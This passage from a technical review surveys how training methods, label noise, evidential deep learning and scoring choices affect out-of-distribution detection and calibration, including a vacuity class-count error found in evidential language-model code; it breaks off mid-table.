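No method beat ordinary training at detecting mistakes. Focal loss and mixup came close. LogitNorm was much better at detecting OOD inputs but was the worst of the training methods at detecting mistakes. Keeping the ordinary network and changing only the score to energy also made OOD detection slightly better and mistake detection considerably worse.

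A single AUROC does not show which confidence thresholds are affected. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing cut the same network's AUROC for detecting mistakes from 0.901 to 0.814. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, the share of mistakes accepted rose only from 43% to 46%. Most of the harm must therefore be among the more confident predictions, which fits the results of Xia and colleagues. By contrast, outlier exposure left the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet essentially unchanged at 0.931, but raised the share of mistakes accepted at the 95% threshold from 30% to 39%.

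Inputs with similar softmax probabilities can have different energies because adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives an example where a familiar image and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.2 and −7.1. Energy can still vary this way under label smoothing, which fixes the gaps between logits but not their overall level. In a broader comparison, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that simple softmax-based scores were best at catching mistakes for both convolutional networks and transformers. For OOD inputs, the best type of score depended on the architecture and on how far the inputs were from the training data.

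### Accurate networks trained on wrong labels

Large datasets often contain wrong labels, and some training methods reach high accuracy anyway, for example by finding suspicious labels and replacing them. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models trained with seven such methods detect OOD inputs, using energy as the main score. They corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at several rates, and also used datasets with real labelling errors.

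Accuracy was a poor predictor of OOD detection. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels corrupted, the methods UNICON and RRL reached almost the same accuracy, 93.7% and 93.9%, but UNICON had an AUROC of 0.929 on far-OOD sets and RRL had 0.511. On CIFAR-100, also with half of the labels corrupted, a third method, DivideMix, had an accuracy of 75.6% and a far-OOD AUROC of 0.604. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but a gap of about 0.4 is hard to attribute to chance.

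Mao and colleagues attribute the failures to familiar images that the network misclassifies with low confidence, whose scores overlap with those of OOD inputs. They call this "uncertainty collapse", but it differs from the forms of collapse defined earlier, in which uncertainty is the same for every input. About 93% of the misclassified images were in the less confident half of the test set. When DivideMix was given corrupted labels instead of clean ones, the network made fewer mistakes, but the AUROC for separating misclassified images from OOD inputs fell from about 0.71 to 0.50.

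The overlap exists but can't explain the worst results. A network's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for correctly and incorrectly classified images, weighted by group size. RRL misclassified only 6% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Even if all of them had looked more unfamiliar than every OOD input, the AUROC for the correctly classified images could not have exceeded 0.54. RRL's energy score therefore failed on images that RRL classified correctly. The overlap could matter more on CIFAR-100, where about a quarter of the predictions are wrong.

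On datasets with real labelling errors, the most accurate method was not always the best at detection. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs, RRL had both the highest accuracy (85.0%) and the highest AUROC (0.977). On Animal-10N, the most accurate method reached 84.1% with an AUROC of 0.830, while UNICON had the best AUROC (0.872) with an accuracy of only 71.7%. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) found that heavy label noise on CIFAR-10 made standard detectors much worse, but that detection remained fairly good in networks trained with methods that model how the labels became corrupted. The choice of method seems to matter at least as much as the presence of noise.

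### When do calibration and detection move together?

Whether these methods help detection depends largely on which inputs they make the network less confident about. Lowering confidence on familiar inputs can improve calibration if the network was overconfident, but it also brings those inputs closer in confidence to OOD ones. Lowering confidence only on OOD inputs helps detection and leaves calibration unchanged. Temperature scaling changes calibration but largely preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, it changed the AUROC for detecting misclassifications by less than 0.02.

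Good calibration doesn't even guarantee a good ranking of familiar inputs. Suppose a network gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred predictions. Half of them are certain to be right, and the other half each have a 60% chance. The network is calibrated, because 80 of the hundred should be right, but it gives both halves the same confidence. Zhu and colleagues call the loss from this failure *grouping loss*. They observed that label smoothing can reduce calibration error while increasing grouping loss.

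Calibration and detection do move together when something damages both. Across Mao and colleagues' networks, calibration error and AUROC had a correlation of about −0.8, so networks with worse calibration tended to be worse detectors. Mixup and CutMix also damaged both on ImageNet. Other networks in Krumpl and colleagues' study show that the link isn't reliable:

| Training | Calibration error | OOD AUROC |
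|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5% | 0.889 |
| AugMix (mixes altered copies of one image) | 1.9% | 0.897 |
| timm D (high-accuracy recipe) | 3.0% | 0.835 |
| Frozen random filters | 2.9% | 0.798 |

AugMix improved both measures. The last two networks were slightly better calibrated than the ordinary one but clearly worse at detection.

The effect on OOD detection also depends on the detection score. Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 with a method for finding weights where small changes barely affect the loss. The network's calibration error fell from 15.0% to 2.3%, and its confidence became better at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. The AUROC for OOD detection fell slightly with the top softmax probability, from 0.742 to 0.729, but rose with the energy score, from 0.764 to 0.802.

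## How well do evidential models detect out-of-distribution inputs in tests?

In published tests, evidential networks' detection of out-of-distribution inputs ranges from near-perfect to far worse than guessing. Much of this variation comes from the dataset, the architecture, the penalty weight and the choice of uncertainty score. In recent comparisons with ordinary softmax networks, Sensoy's original method does no better and is sometimes clearly worse.

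### Six evidential methods on two datasets

Shen and colleagues ran the fullest of the earlier comparisons. They trained six evidential methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, five times each, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks. One of the six, Natural Posterior Networks, is a successor to Posterior Networks that uses a single density estimate instead of one per class. They tested the methods on four OOD sets of 10,000 images each: house numbers, pictures of clothing, Tiny ImageNet, and corrupted copies of the familiar test images (blurred, with shuffled pixels or with altered contrast).

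The table averages their AUROCs over the four sets, with mutual information as the score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | 0.943 | 0.706 |
| Sensoy's method | 0.929 | 0.669 |
| Posterior Networks | 0.918 | 0.673 |
| Fisher-EDL | 0.899 | 0.680 |
| Prior Networks (reverse KL) | 0.760 | 0.706 |
| Natural Posterior Networks | 0.200 | 0.487 |

Some of the gaps between methods on CIFAR-10 are larger than the variation between runs. Belief Matching scored 0.936 on clothing and Sensoy's method scored 0.903, and each varied by about 0.006. On house numbers, the two methods scored 0.975 and 0.962, which are too close to tell which method is better.

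On CIFAR-100, the first five methods cannot be ranked reliably. Belief Matching's AUROC on house numbers varied by almost 0.1 between runs, and Posterior Networks' AUROC on corrupted images varied more. The training dataset mattered more than the choice among these five methods. Sensoy's method separated corrupted images from clean ones almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 (AUROC 0.987) but was at chance on CIFAR-100 (0.505).

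Prior Networks were the only method trained with OOD examples, and they gained little from them. For CIFAR-100, the training outliers came from Tiny ImageNet, which was also one of the test sets. Prior Networks still scored only 0.616 on Tiny ImageNet, while Sensoy's method scored 0.737 without any training outliers. Shen and colleagues saw the training loss fluctuate as its terms for familiar and OOD inputs conflicted. Detection improved when they removed batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations using statistics of each training batch. They think this explains why earlier papers reported such different results for Prior Networks.

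An AUROC of 0.2 means that Natural Posterior Networks ranked the inputs almost backwards. With differential entropy as the score, the same networks had AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.70 on the four CIFAR-10 tests. For the other five methods, switching to differential entropy changed the average CIFAR-10 AUROC by less than 0.04.

The comparison includes no ordinary softmax network or plain ensemble, so it can't show whether evidential training improved detection. It does include evidential networks trained to imitate ensembles. These did better on CIFAR-100, and a later section covers them.

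### Weaker penalties gave better detection

Shen and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with penalty weights λ of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. Smaller weights generally gave a higher average AUROC. Their main comparison used 0.0001 by default, so the results above come from a favourable setting. The Re-EDL experiments described earlier, which varied the weight of Sensoy's own penalty, showed a similar trend.

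Detection improved when λ was lowered, which is hard to reconcile with reading S as a measure of the network's knowledge. At the optimum, lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises S on familiar images from 20 to 10,010, although the training set is the same 40,000 images. If S counted evidence, one would expect such a large exaggeration to make it less useful for detection.

A simpler reading is that λ sets how far training raises S for familiar images above the no-evidence level. Training does not directly raise S for OOD images, so theirs may rise less. Multiplying every S by a thousand would not change the AUROC, so the improvement must come from raising S unevenly. At λ = 0.1, the target S is only about 10 units above the no-evidence level, and ordinary fitting errors could easily hide the difference between familiar and OOD images. Shen and colleagues compare the process to training an energy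 score, an interpretation the next section examines.

The sweep shows that an evidential method's AUROC means little without the penalty weight used in training. The sweep used only one in-distribution dataset and tested no penalty weight below 0.0001, so it does not show that the penalty should be as small as possible.

### Which number should the detector use?

The same Dirichlet distribution can give a good detector or a poor one, depending on the score. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing*, argue that the score should match what training optimises. They analyse the expected log loss, ψ(S) − ψ(α_c), and show that it can be small only if the correct class's raw output exceeds the others by a wide margin. They define the margin as

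M = Σ_{j≠c} (z_c − z_j)

and prove that the loss is at least

ln(1 + (K − 1) · min(1, exp(−M)))

With three classes and raw outputs of (2, 1, 0), the margin is 3 and the loss is at least 0.09 if class 1 is correct. If class 3 is correct, the margin is −3 and the loss is at least 1.10.

Support vector machines (SVMs) are classifiers that explicitly maximise a margin. Their decision boundary depends only on training examples near it or on the wrong side of it. Li and colleagues show that the gradient of the evidential loss is similar, in that examples barely affect the last layer once the classifier assigns nearly all belief to their correct class. On toy data, the trained evidential classifier almost coincided with a multi-class SVM.

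However, this link is not specific to evidential training. With two classes, the lower bound equals the ordinary softmax log loss, capped at ln 2. The gradient of the ordinary loss also gives little weight to well-classified examples, though the weight depends on probabilities instead of beliefs. A large-margin argument therefore can't explain why an evidential network would detect OOD inputs better than a softmax one.

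From this link, Li and colleagues derive a test for uncertainty scores, which they call the optimization-consistency principle. For any two training examples, the one with the lower loss must not get the higher uncertainty. Vacuity fails this test. Suppose two images of class 1 get α = (10, 1, 1) and α = (10, 10, 1). The first prediction is clear and correct, with a loss of 0.19, while the second is split between two classes, with a loss of 0.77. Yet the first has the higher vacuity, 0.25 compared with 0.14.

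That is partly by design, since vacuity is meant to measure the amount of evidence regardless of whether it conflicts. The principle also rules out too much if it really applies to any two examples. An image of class 1 with α = (100, 30, 1) has a loss of 0.27, higher than the 0.19 for (10, 1, 1), but differential entropy rates it as more certain. So does the new score that Li and colleagues propose, *margin-aware predictive uncertainty* (MPU):

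MPU = (K − 1) · α_top − (sum of the other α_k)

Here α_top is the parameter of the predicted class. Despite the name, a high MPU means certainty, so a detector flags low values. The formula can be rewritten as S · (K · p_top − 1), where p_top is the top probability, which shows that it combines the amount of evidence with how one-sided the evidence is. The three distributions from the first section illustrate the difference:

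| α | Vacuity | MPU |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (28, 1, 1) | 0.1 | 54 |
| (10, 10, 10) | 0.1 | 0 |

Unlike vacuity, MPU cannot separate the first from the third, because neither favours any class. It therefore loses the distinction between ignorance and ambiguity that evidential learning was supposed to provide.

This trade-off benefited detection. *Stop Guessing* compares four scores on a VGG-16 that was trained on CIFAR-10 with the expected log loss and no penalty, and reached 93.4% accuracy. The table gives AUPR, which can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the OOD sets differ in size.

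| OOD set | Vacuity | Mutual information | Differential entropy | MPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 49.0 | 84.3 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 88.9 |
| Traffic signs | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.7 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 43.2 | 68.6 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Food-101 | 45.7 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

Replacing vacuity with MPU raised AUPR by 19 to 38 points without retraining, but older scores already gave nearly all of that gain. MPU's lead over differential entropy was at most 1.9 points, and almost zero on house numbers. That lead is similar in size to the variation between runs in other evidential experiments. On videos of human actions, MPU's AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.771 for an earlier evidential method designed for video.

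The order of the four scores also depends on the loss, and other losses gave a different order. Without a penalty, nothing discourages a network from giving an unfamiliar image plenty of evidence spread over several classes, which vacuity would read as knowledge. That may be why vacuity did so badly here. (Vacuity has a separate problem in tests on language models, which the next section covers.)

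### Comparisons with softmax networks and ensembles

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used a software package of the same name to benchmark 23 methods, including the baselines that Shen and colleagues left out. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, with three runs per method. The table gives AUROCs and their variation between runs.

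| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.777 ± 0.002 | 0.779 ± 0.003 | 0.872 ± 0.001 | 0.912 ± 0.014 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 ± 0.001 | 0.820 ± 0.002 | 0.901 ± 0.001 | 0.928 ± 0.003 |
| Sensoy's method | 0.735 ± 0.002 | 0.743 ± 0.005 | 0.861 ± 0.007 | 0.890 ± 0.022 |
| Posterior Networks | 0.547 ± 0.021 | 0.564 ± 0.012 | 0.837 ± 0.002 | 0.887 ± 0.008 |

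On ImageNet, Sensoy's method had an AUROC about 0.04 lower than the ordinary network's, a gap many times the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.022 for far-OOD inputs, no more than the variation between runs, and 0.011 for near-OOD inputs, only slightly more than the variation. The ensemble clearly outperformed the ordinary network in all four comparisons except far-OOD inputs on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, Natural Posterior Networks again tended to rate in-distribution inputs as more likely to be OOD than the actual OOD inputs, with AUROCs of 0.256 and 0.220, so Shen's strange result was not limited to one study.

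Evidential methods also did worse than the ordinary network at rejecting their own mistakes. The benchmark measures this by rejecting a growing share of predictions, starting with the most uncertain, and averaging the accuracy of those that remain. On ImageNet, this average was 0.927 for the ordinary network, 0.907 for Sensoy's method and 0.935 for the ensemble.

ImageNet's thousand classes make it hard for evidential losses, as the earlier analysis of stalled training predicts. The fine-tuning also started from weights trained with an ordinary loss, which may have favoured the ordinary network. The choice of score may also have put the evidential method at a disadvantage. The benchmark used the measure proposed in each method's original paper, presumably vacuity for Sensoy's method. The results in *Stop Guessing* suggest that another score might have done better, though they concern a different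 loss.

Some of the evidential networks seem to have failed to learn. In a separate test, each method started with a thousand labelled examples of capital letters and chose which others to have labelled. Accuracy averaged 17.7% for Sensoy's method, compared with 93.4% for an ordinary network that chose examples at random. A poor choice of examples could hardly cause a gap that large. That test used small networks on a table of numerical features, so it doesn't prove that the image networks had the same problem, but it is a reason to doubt that the benchmark results show the best that evidential training can do.

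Hofman and colleagues also show that the choice of score matters a lot for ensembles. Their CIFAR-10 ensemble had an AUROC of 0.901 on CIFAR-100 with mutual information, but only 0.799 with an epistemic score based on the zero-one loss. That drop is more than three times the ensemble's advantage over an ordinary network on the same test. The zero-one score is exactly zero whenever all the members agree on the most likely class. They agree on most inputs from both datasets, so the score can't distinguish those inputs.

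Results differ on medical images. Tang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on images of blood cells and tested them on three other kinds of medical image. Each AUROC below is an average over five runs that varied by less than 0.01.

| Method | Accuracy | Colon tissue | Kidney cells | Abdominal scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80% | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Ensemble of five | 90% | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
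| Sensoy's method | 83% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Fisher-EDL | 90% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Re-EDL | 86% | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

Sensoy's method did worst on all three sets and scored far below chance on the abdominal scans, but softmax was also below chance on average. Re-EDL beat the softmax network and, on average, the ensemble, so not every evidential method fails this way. Natural Posterior Networks did better still, averaging 0.65, although they scored below chance on CIFAR-10 in two other studies.

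The differences are much larger than the variation between runs, but that variation doesn't reflect choices shared by all runs, such as the length of training. Ensembling raised accuracy by ten points, an unusually large gain that suggests the single softmax networks were poorly trained. Training them better might change how the methods rank.

### Hard inputs and unfamiliar inputs

Some familiar inputs get little evidence because they are hard to classify. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) traces this to Sensoy's penalty, which removes evidence for wrong classes. Where two classes overlap, the model assigns every example some evidence for the wrong class, so the penalty lowers the total strength S even if the training set contains thousands of such examples.

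To test this idea, they trained networks on handwritten digits and several text datasets, including newsgroup posts on 20 topics and film reviews labelled positive or negative. They used the plug-in log loss with Sensoy's penalty. For each class, they compared S with *recall*, the share of that class's examples that the network labels correctly. They also trained simple classifiers to predict an input's class from S alone.

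Davies and colleagues found that in some text tasks, guessing an input's class from S alone was as accurate as the network's own classification. If S measured only familiarity, it should reveal little about the class when all classes are well represented in training. They attribute the link between S and class to differences in how often the network misclassifies each class. The link was weak or absent in Prior Networks and in another method that trains on artificially generated OOD examples.

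These comparison methods differ from Sensoy's in both loss and training data, so the experiment can't show that the penalty is the cause. But the explanation fits the optimum worked out earlier, where vacuity under Sensoy's loss depended on how mixed the labels were, not on how many examples the network had seen. A detector built on S could then reject a whole category of familiar inputs. Suppose posts on an easily recognised topic have a vacuity of 0.05, posts on two similar topics have a vacuity of 0.4, and OOD posts have a vacuity of 0.3. Any threshold that catches the OOD posts also flags everything on the two similar topics.

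This confusion could be a serious problem in particle physics. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce *jets*, cone-shaped sprays of particles, and a jet unlike any known type might be a sign of new physics. Evidential networks are attractive here because physicists would like fast networks to help decide which collisions to keep. *Evidential deep learning for uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection in jet identification* (Khot, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied Sensoy's method to three simulated datasets with two, five and ten types of jet, and compared its uncertainty estimates with those of ensembles and Bayesian networks.

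Khot and colleagues report pitfalls in using evidential uncertainty to find anomalies, and a way of computing the uncertainty that worked better than the original. They also found that Sensoy's penalty schedule didn't always work best, so they multiplied it by an adjustable factor between 0 and 1. For an input that is equally likely to belong to either of two classes, a factor of 0.1 lowers the optimal vacuity from 0.89 to 0.36. A training setting could therefore determine whether an ordinary but ambiguous jet looks like a discovery.

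But counting ambiguity as uncertainty can also help detection. MPU does so deliberately, and it far outperformed vacuity on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified only about 7% of familiar images there, so few of them were ambiguous, while OOD images may often produce evidence for several classes. MPU should flag a larger share of familiar inputs as OOD when classes overlap heavily, but *Stop Guessing* reports that MPU's advantage grew on CIFAR-100, where mistakes are more common, so this effect may be smaller than expected.

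### Deliberately perturbed inputs

None of the tests above use inputs designed to fool the detector. *Adversarial* perturbations are small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to mislead a network. They can make evidential networks, like other networks, confidently misclassify a familiar image or treat an OOD image as familiar.

Kopetzki and colleagues (2021) tried to make evidential networks more robust by smoothing their predictions over small changes to the input. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025) write in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution* that this helps but still leaves the networks overconfident under attack. In their example, an attacker perturbs a picture of clothing shown to a network trained on handwritten digits. As the perturbation grows, the network's total evidence rises until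 the picture passes as a digit.

Conflict-aware EDL needs no retraining. It runs the network on several versions of each input, altered in ways that should not affect the label. It then measures how much the evidence for each class varies between versions and how often several classes have strong evidence at once. The more conflict it finds, the more it reduces the evidence. For example, if a class's α is 40 for all three versions of an image, there is no variation. If the values are 70, 5 and 45, the mean is still 40, but the standard deviation is about two-thirds of the mean, which suggests that the evidence depends on irrelevant details.

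Barker and colleagues measured coverage, the share of inputs that the system accepts. Their method cut coverage by up to about 55% for OOD inputs and up to about 90% for attacked inputs, with little reduction for familiar inputs. These figures are the best cases across many combinations of datasets and attacks. The method also needs a forward pass for every version of the input, so it loses part of the speed that made evidential networks attractive.

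Another approach is to train on attacked images. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared existing methods of this kind and found that several made networks more accurate under attack but worse at ranking their predictions by uncertainty. Such a network makes fewer mistakes, but an uncertainty threshold can miss a larger share of them.

An alternative defence, evidential adversarial training, looks for the perturbation that most changes the values of ln α_k, then trains the network to keep those values stable. This limits changes to both the predicted probabilities and the total strength, S. If no ln α_k moves by more than 0.1, S changes by at most about 11% and each class probability by at most about 22%. On CIFAR-10, the method gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier defences.

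Sournac and colleagues tested whether networks could reject their own mistakes, not whether they could detect OOD inputs. Their score was the entropy of the mean prediction, which doesn't use S and which an ordinary softmax network can also compute.

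## Does a good detection score show that the uncertainty is meaningful?

A good detection score shows that a model ranks inputs usefully, but not that its uncertainty measures how much it knows. In their *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues describe OOD detection as the usual proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, because an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the clearest case of ignorance. But the uncertainty may be a familiar kind of detection score with a new name. The test may also be faulty, or epistemic uncertainty may be the wrong quantity for detection.

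### Total evidence as an energy score

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* computes its energy score from an ordinary classifier's logits. Shen and colleagues showed that each part of that method has a counterpart in an evidential network with ν = 1/λ:

| | Energy-based detector | Evidential network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive output for class k | exp(z_k) | α_k |
| Predicted probability | exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j) | α_k / S |
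| Energy | −ln Σ_j exp(z_j) | −ln S |
| Energy target, familiar inputs | m_in | −ln ν |
| Energy target, OOD inputs | m_out | −ln K |

With ten classes and ν = 100, the target energy is −4.61 for familiar inputs and −2.30 for unfamiliar ones. At the optimum of the evidential loss, S is 110 and the energy is −4.70, just below the target for familiar inputs. A flat Dirichlet has S = 10 and an energy of −2.30, which matches the target for unfamiliar inputs. Both methods therefore train the network to predict the right class while giving familiar inputs low energy.

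Vacuity is an increasing function of this energy, since K/S = K · exp(energy). For any one network, ranking inputs by either one therefore gives the same AUROC.

The correspondence is not exact, however. The energy loss stops penalising a familiar input once its energy falls below m_in, whereas the evidential loss pulls S towards K + ν from both sides. More importantly, the energy loss uses OOD examples to raise their energy, and among the evidential methods only Prior Networks do this. For Belief Matching and Posterior Networks, the last row of the table is a hoped-for result that training does not enforce, so the mapping explains what training does to familiar inputs but not why S should be lower on unfamiliar ones.

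Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as energy-based OOD detectors than as measures of knowledge. The correspondence alone would not establish this, because a quantity could be both an energy and a good measure of knowledge. The stronger argument is that the fixed target depends on λ and not on how much data the network has seen.

A practitioner might reply that a working detector is useful whatever people call it. Shen and colleagues accept this and say that evidential networks can still be efficient OOD detectors.

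But the distinction matters when people use vacuity for other decisions. Suppose a hospital's network has a vacuity of about 0.09 for common and rare tumours alike. Someone who interprets vacuity as lack of knowledge would see no special reason to collect more images of the rare tumours, even if the training set had only five of them. The practitioner's reply also assumes that the detector works at least as well as simpler ones, but on ImageNet an ordinary softmax network beat the evidential networks.

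### Vacuity and the number of classes

Some good scores come from mistakes in the test. Vacuity, K/S, depends directly on the number of classes, K. With four classes and S = 8, vacuity is 0.50. Adding a fifth class with no evidence increases both K and S by 1, which raises vacuity to 5/9, or about 0.56, although the total evidence is unchanged.

McNamara (2026) proved in *Rethinking Vacuity for OOD Detection in Evidential Deep Learning* that adding a class leaves vacuity unchanged only if the new class's α equals the average α of the existing classes. In this example, the new class would need one unit of evidence. That rarely happens, because evidential training pushes evidence for wrong classes towards zero.

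The problem arises when language models answer multiple-choice questions, because the number of options can vary. To make such a model evidential, researchers convert its raw outputs for the answer letters into evidence. McNamara fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B with Sensoy's loss on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. The OOD set was ARC-Challenge, which also has four-option science questions. McNamara then kept every prediction fixed and added empty classes to the vacuity calculation:

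| Classes counted, familiar | Classes counted, OOD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.570 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.842 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.888 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.922 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.570 |

Adding one empty class raised the AUROC from 0.570 to 0.842. Adding the same number of classes to both sets did not change it, because vacuity still ranks the questions by S alone.

The size of the jump also shows that the model gave many familiar and OOD questions similar amounts of evidence. Adding an empty fifth class raises vacuity by less than 25%, yet it changed the order of at least 27% of the pairs. The two vacuities in each of those pairs must already have been within 25% of each other.

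McNamara found this error in the published code for IB-EDL, an evidential method for language models. IB-EDL limits how much information the model's internal representation keeps, to discourage unnecessary evidence. McNamara could roughly reproduce its high detection scores with the published code, but not with a separate implementation. The published code counted five classes for two OOD sets whose questions have only four options. The table shows the AUROC of vacuity from the published code with five classes and with four.

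| OOD set | Five classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.947 | 0.642 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.940 | 0.580 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.913 | 0.612 |

The code was right about CommonsenseQA, which has five options. McNamara removed the fifth option to make the set comparable with the four-option training set. Even with a correct count, a high score for distinguishing four-option questions from five-option ones means little, because counting the options would separate them perfectly.

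Evidential language models may still be useful as detectors despite these corrections. The ARC questions are a hard test because they resemble the training questions. McNamara also used mathematics questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and counted four classes for both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. In the separate implementation, the AUROC was 0.804 for IB-EDL and 0.907 for Sensoy's method. IB-EDL also remained well calibrated. McNamara presents the problem as a flaw in the evaluation, not in the method.

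Standard image tests avoid the error because K is the same for familiar and OOD inputs. A CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, outputs ten classes for every image. When K does vary, it can also affect other scores. Entropy can reach 0.69 with two classes and 2.30 with ten. McNamara points to a study that trained a language model on two-class product reviews and used ten-class questions as the OOD set, so part of the difference in entropy may have come from the number of classes.

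Even a correctly run test measures more than the quality of the uncertainty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, warn that AUROC depends on both the properties of the uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test data. Mutual information's good results may therefore not carry over to other kinds of shift.

### Does more data make epistemic uncertainty useless for detection?

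Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not solve OOD detection. With unlimited training data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes, although unfamiliar inputs still exist. A detector based on this uncertainty would therefore get worse as the model learned more.

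They illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. The classifier was a single linear layer on top of the features of an ImageNet network. They approximated the distribution over the layer's weights with a Gaussian. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching that of a network with one fixed set of weights.

Other researchers say that epistemic uncertainty vanishes only where there is data. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, found that this uncertainty fell as the training set grew but rose on unrelated test sets. They concluded that enough data can remove it, except on OOD inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, note that plausible models may still disagree outside the range of the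 data, even with infinitely many examples. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) divides epistemic uncertainty into a statistical part, which is low when training data is plentiful, and an OOD part, which can stay large.

Which side is right depends on what shapes the candidate models can take away from the data. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the labels have noise of standard deviation 1, and every candidate model is a straight line through the origin. The uncertainty about the prediction at x = 100 has a standard deviation of about 10 after 300 examples and 0.1 after three million, because the data determine the slope, which determines the prediction everywhere. If the candidate models can also bend at x = 1, the examples provide no information about the slope beyond that point, and the uncertainty at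 x = 100 stays large no matter how many examples there are.

The linear layer in the experiment by Li and colleagues resembles the straight line in that ordinary data can determine nearly all of its weights, which leaves little room for disagreement anywhere. The experiment is a fair warning about that kind of model, but it does not show that epistemic uncertainty must vanish on OOD inputs in general.

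*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an exact counterexample with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. Labels at input 0 are fair coin flips. The label at input 1 is always the same, but a hidden coin flip decided in advance whether it is "yes" or "no". If every training example is at input 0, the mutual information at input 1 stays at ln 2 (about 0.69), however many examples there are. A single label at input 1 reduces it to zero.

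This uncertainty is epistemic because someone who knew the hidden flip wouldn't have it. More data of the same kind can't reduce it, but different data can. Similarly, another million scans of adults might not show how a disease looks in children. Young argues that users can't tell from a single epistemic score whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

The boundary between rare and absent inputs is gradual. If one training example in 10,000 comes from input 1, the mutual information there still averages 0.63 after 1,000 examples and falls to about 0.005 after 50,000.

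However, the measured disagreement between networks can vanish even when the true epistemic uncertainty doesn't. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a noisier version of the two-input problem, where the true mutual information is 0.368. The ensemble estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 by the end. Training covered many versions of the problem, with the hidden flip coming out each way equally often, so every network learned to answer 50%. That shared answer expressed uncertainty, but the ensemble score fell because it measures only disagreement between networks.

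An ensemble that trains on a single dataset may behave differently. Young analysed linear models with more weights than training examples, all of which fit the data exactly. Their disagreement at an input x is

a² · r(x)

where a is the spread of the random starting weights and r(x) is the squared length of the part of x that no combination of training inputs can reproduce. For a Bayesian whose prior has spread b, the correct variance is b² · r(x). If a is twice b, the ensemble reports four times too much uncertainty at every input. Its ranking is still exactly right, so no test based on AUROC could reveal the error.

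Li and colleagues also object that a classifier's uncertainty is about which label to choose, not whether the input is unfamiliar. Persistent disagreement does not answer this objection. Every plausible cat-and-dog classifier might agree that a certain airplane is a dog. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and found that its features for dogs overlapped heavily with its features for cats. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. A familiar image can also have an uncertain label. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, and scores based on the logits separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

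Model disagreement is therefore a reasonable warning sign when it appears, but its absence does not show that an input is familiar.

### Different decisions need different scores

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared the ideal rules for several tasks. For OOD detection, the best score is the density ratio described earlier, which compares how common an input is among OOD inputs with how common it is among familiar ones. The ratio doesn't depend on the labels or the classifier's predictions. Because it depends on which OOD inputs the test contains, the same image could be easy to flag in one test and hard in another.

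Paplhám and colleagues measure epistemic uncertainty by the *regret*, which is the model's expected loss at an input x minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve there. The regret is zero when the prediction is the best possible, even if the outcome is random. For an exact Bayesian model, mutual information is the regret the model should expect under the log loss. The table gives three invented inputs for a yes-or-no question.

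| Input | Predicted chance of "yes" | True chance | OOD density ÷ familiar density | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
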